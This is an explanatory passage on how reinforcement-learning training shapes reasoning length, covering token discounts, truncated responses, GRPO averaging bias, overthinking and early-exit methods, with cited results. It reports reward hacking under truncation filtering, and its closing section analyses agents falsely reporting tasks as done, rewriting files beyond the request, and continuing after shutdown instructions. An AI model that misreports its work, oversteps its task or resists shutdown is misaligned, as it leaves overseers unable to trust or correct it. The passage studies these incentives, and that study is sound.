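If training doesn't penalize token use, rechecking is best, even if it takes a million tokens. This small example shows how training can lead to over-verification. With a small penalty per token, the model should work out the answer and stop, while with a large penalty it should guess.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply a discount γ for each token, which has nearly the same effect as a small charge. If p is the chance of success and L the average length of a successful response, the expected discounted reward is approximately

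p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

When γ is very close to 1, p determines which policy is best, and L only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold for γ above which the best policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

The threshold depends on how much accuracy the extra tokens buy. In the table, rechecking adds one percentage point and 1,500 tokens, so it stays the best plan only while the charge is below about 0.000007 per token. Developers don't know such margins in advance. Ayoub and colleagues tried several discounts and, for each model and dataset, chose the one that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training. These are some of their results on math tests:

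| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Because of how the discount was chosen, these results show that a harmless discount often exists, not that every discount is harmless. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts made responses shorter but could reduce accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the grader needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

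### When a response reaches the length limit

Developers also limit the length of responses because long ones are expensive to generate. The software truncates, or cuts off, any response that reaches the limit. A truncated response usually has no final answer to grade, and the grader can't distinguish one that needed another hundred tokens from one that was making no progress.

The effect on training depends on how the algorithm compares responses. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several responses to the same question. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All tokens in a response share its advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

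Suppose the model answers the pump question four times. Two responses are right, one is wrong, and one reaches the limit. The developer could score the truncated response as a failure or leave it out of the update, and in the latter case could still count it in the group's average or not:

| Treatment of the truncated response | Each right response | Wrong response | Truncated response |
|---|---|---|---|
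| Score it as a failure | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it out, but count it in the average | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leave it out of both | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |

Scoring a response as a failure because it was cut off at the token limit discourages every token in it, including any sound reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, argues that this gives the model a misleading training signal about whether its reasoning was valid. The paper tests leaving truncated responses out of the update, which it calls overlong filtering. It also proposes a penalty that increases with length. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, the penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at the limit. A correct answer normally receives a reward of 1, so a correct answer with 18,432 tokens, halfway between 16,384 and the limit, receives 0.5.

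The paper reports how a 32-billion-parameter model scored on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, as the researchers added one technique after another:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + a looser cap on how much unlikely tokens can gain | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dropping questions the model always or never gets right | 50 |

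Filtering added 6 points and the graded penalty 3, but each technique's gain may depend on the ones added before it. Some of the differences are also small compared with the noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on another reasoning model, gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for scores averaged over 32 runs of this test.

Later work found that the benefit of filtering depends on the token limit. In AceReason-Nemotron 1.1's first training stage, where the limit was about 8,000 tokens, roughly 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit, and filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained with filtering scored lower than the one trained without it, with 70.2 against 71.4 on AIME 2024 and 45.1 against 48.0 on one version of a coding test.

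The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found a drawback of filtering even at 8,000 tokens, where about 40% of responses were initially too long. If truncated responses score 0, then

accuracy in training = share of responses that fit × accuracy of those that fit.

A model can increase the share of its responses that fit within the length limit by writing less. This is mostly what happened in the first 100 steps when truncated responses were scored as failures, while accuracy fell among the responses that fit. When the Skywork researchers left truncated responses out of both the update and the average, accuracy among the responses that fit improved instead. But the share of truncated responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy declined, which the Skywork report calls "a form of reward hacking."

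The table of advantages suggests why. Under that treatment, a wrong answer gets −1.41 and a truncated response gets 0, so when the model can't solve a question, it scores higher by running into the limit than by stopping with a wrong answer. When the models were later tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, all the treatments reached the same accuracy. Scoring truncated responses as failures shortened the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, so the researchers used that treatment.

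*Part I* (2025) compared training techniques on Qwen3 models and examined the truncated responses. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, many were repeating themselves and couldn't end normally. In models already trained to follow instructions, these repetitive responses made up a growing share of the truncated ones as training went on. Filtering kept this share low. The paper concludes that penalizing truncated responses damages a model's ability to predict the end token. A truncated response contains no end token, so the penalty discourages what the model wrote without directly showing it where it should have stopped.

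This is consistent with the Skywork result, since filtering can produce more truncated responses while fewer of them are stuck in loops. In *Part I*, filtering at 20,000 tokens also made responses longer. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trains coding models, filters out only some of the truncated responses, and never those whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128. When it filtered out more, responses grew faster and performance peaked sooner, but at a lower level.

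Developers can also avoid the choice by interrupting the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) inserts a phrase telling the model that time is up at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, so the model still gives an answer. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance. *DLER* (2025) found that a simple length penalty, which gives zero reward to any response over a target length, worked about as well as more elaborate formulas and required much less training time, because generation can stop at the target.

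The reverse mistake is to reward length. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a reward that grew in proportion to response length, in addition to the reward for a correct answer. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were reaching the length limit, and performance fell severely.

### How averaging can favor long wrong answers

A model can learn to write long responses even if nothing in its reward depends on length. GRPO originally averaged the update over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by length in this way creates a bias.

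Suppose two wrong answers to the pump question both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token in the long one gets −0.001, so the update discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, tokens in shorter ones get a stronger push upward. The model therefore learns to give shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

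Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' correction, divides by a fixed number instead of the response's length. It also stops dividing advantages by their standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

In tests by Liu and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept lengthening responses after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Many researchers had taken growing length as a sign that models were learning to reflect on their work, but Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's bias explains part of the growth.

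DAPO's correction gives every token in a batch equal weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that, as a side effect, whichever group of responses has more tokens, right or wrong, gets more weight in the update. If two right responses have 500 tokens each and two wrong ones have 1,500 each, the update puts three times as much weight on discouraging the wrong responses as on encouraging the right ones. Averaging within each response first would give both groups equal weight.

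How much the original bias matters is less clear. *R²PO* (2026) compared a baseline model with one trained by GRPO on 100 grade-school math problems. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the baseline and 295 for the GRPO model, while right answers averaged 212 for both. That fits the theory, but the increase is only 5% and could be chance with so few problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones under GRPO's averaging. But hard problems would also produce that pattern, because they take more work and the model gets them wrong more often.

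*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong responses roughly balance, but is stronger in GSPO, a related method. In *Part I*, giving every token equal weight improved training for models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, but averaging within each response usually worked better for a model that had. So the correction removes a real bias but doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

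### Reasoning past the answer

Researchers have several ways to measure how long a model continues after it could have stopped. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) interrupts the reasoning at each step, asks for a trial answer, and finds the first step at which the trial answer matches the model's final answer. Across five models and five benchmarks, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. The final answer may be wrong, so this method measures when the model settled on an answer rather than when it solved the problem.

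*DyCon* (2026) instead has another language model find the first step at which the *correct* answer appears. For the median response, that step came 32.7% of the way through the reasoning for QwQ-32B and 42.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly checks after every sentence whether the reasoning so far contains a verifiably correct answer.

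These percentages are better read as an upper limit on waste, since some of the text after the first correct answer may be useful. *Dynamic Rollout Editing* explicitly doesn't assume that all of it is wasted. The researchers have the correct answer to check against, which the model lacks. If the model writes "30 minutes" after a rough estimate, checking the arithmetic once may be sensible.

Some continued reasoning clearly does harm. In two AIME 2025 examples from *Know When to Stop* (2026), a model repeatedly reached the right answers, 279 and 237, but kept returning to whether they were correct until it ran out of tokens and gave no final answer. After training with the paper's method, the model checked briefly and answered both correctly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the failure is.

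A model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, which makes the answer worse. To detect harm, researchers have to compare the model's current answer with its later one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) calls the probability that the current answer is right the *commitment*, and the probability that the eventual answer will be right the *verdict*. Two chains of reasoning may both have a verdict of 50%, but commitments of 75% and 25%. It would be better to stop the first and let the second continue, but someone who tracked only the verdict couldn't tell them apart.

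The paper also warns against concluding that longer reasoning reduces accuracy because very long responses are less accurate. Suppose that at 2,000 tokens, half the chains still running are on easy problems, with 90% of their current answers right, and half are on hard problems, with 30% right. By 4,000 tokens, the easy chains have finished and accuracy on the hard problems has risen to 35%. Accuracy among the chains still running has fallen from 60% to 35%, even though further reasoning improved the answers to the hard problems.

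### Making the model stop sooner

Early-exit methods end a model's reasoning while it is running. The simplest method sets a token budget. When the model reaches it, the method inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by a request for the final answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that the model can still do needless checking within the budget. The paper's method waits until the model starts to reflect on its work, then asks it to judge whether its reasoning is sufficient. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes early-exit methods from routing, which decides before the model starts whether a question needs long reasoning.

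*TERMINATOR* (2026) predicts whether the model has already written the answer it will end with. Developers can train such a predictor without knowing which answers are correct, because every completed response contains its own final answer. If its predictions were always right, stopping once that answer appears would save the 41–52% of tokens that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* measured, without changing any final answer. But it couldn't preserve a correct answer that the model would later abandon, because it stops only at the answer the model would have ended with.

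Developers can instead train the model to propose an ending. In *ESTAR* (2026), the model learns to produce a special stop token during its reasoning. In training, the software prompts the model for an answer at that point and ends the response if the answer is right. In use, the right answer isn't known, so a separate classifier scores the proposed ending, and the model continues reasoning if the score is below 0.9.

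Training a model on examples of stopping can make it reason for longer. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes this effect in early experiments that used long reasoning cut off at 20,000 tokens, with an ending added. The developers suspect that the model learned phrases such as "Alternatively," which tend to start another line of thought. They therefore tried training only on the tokens that end the reasoning and the response, so that the model would learn to stop without learning to imitate the long reasoning before it.

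Pressure to be brief can also make a model stop too soon. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model that changes too quickly under a discount may learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they limit how far each update can move it. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge code, reports that a penalty that was always active shortened the median response from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and from ten turns to seven, but also lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%.

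*Beyond the Verdict* applies its length penalty only during some phases of training, and only to responses that earn a reward of at least 0.9. The response must also be longer than three quarters of the best responses to the same task, and at least a quarter of all responses to that task must share the top reward. These conditions avoid discouraging long attempts on hard tasks, where the model may need one to succeed even once. If the penalty also applied to failures, the model would do best on problems it couldn't solve by giving up immediately, and it might never discover a solution.

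### Agents that submit their own work

An agent's episode contains many responses and tool calls, so developers often give it a separate action to declare the task finished. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a coding agent saves its changes to a file and then has to run a specific command to submit them. It gets at most 60 turns in training and 150 in evaluation, where the higher limit leaves room for reading and verifying before it submits. An agent that works well under the shorter limit has to decide whether to use the extra turns.

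*FrogNano* (2026) bases a coding agent's reward on both solving the task and stopping. The agent gets 1 if it solves the task and finishes within a set number of tokens, and gradually less if it needs more. It gets 0.5 if it solves the task but hits a limit before finishing, and 0 if it doesn't solve the task. An agent that has solved the task can therefore gain up to 0.5 by declaring that it is done. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any run that is cut off before it reaches its stopping condition, because a partial run can't be graded reliably.

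Rewards like these encourage agents to finish, but not necessarily to be honest about whether they have. Suppose the pump agent can't fill the tank. If it admits this, it earns 0. If it reports that the tank is full, the grader believes it with probability f and pays 1, so the false report has an expected reward of f. A penalty of k for each false report that the grader catches changes this to

f − (1 − f)k,

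and admitting failure is better only if k is greater than f/(1 − f). If the grader believes one false report in five, a penalty of more than 0.25 is enough. If it believes nine in ten, the penalty has to be more than 9. And if the grader only reads the report, training can also raise f by making false reports more convincing.

A grader that inspects the result is harder to mislead. *Training the Whole Agent* applies the submitted changes to a fresh copy of the software and tests them there, so a confident message doesn't help. But in a scheme like *FrogNano*'s, an agent that submits broken code earns 0, the same as one that admits it couldn't find a solution. Submitting code that has any chance of working therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting failure. The agents in Wang and colleagues' test that called "done" while the connection was still too slow may have learned to do so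 from rewards like these, though the test didn't examine their training.

Rewarding an agent for passing tests doesn't necessarily discourage it from doing more than the owner asked. If the tests cover only the requested repair, an agent that also rewrites an unrelated file earns the same reward, minus any penalty for the extra tokens. Some models have also kept working after being told to shut down, and researchers disagree about how much ambiguous instructions explain this.
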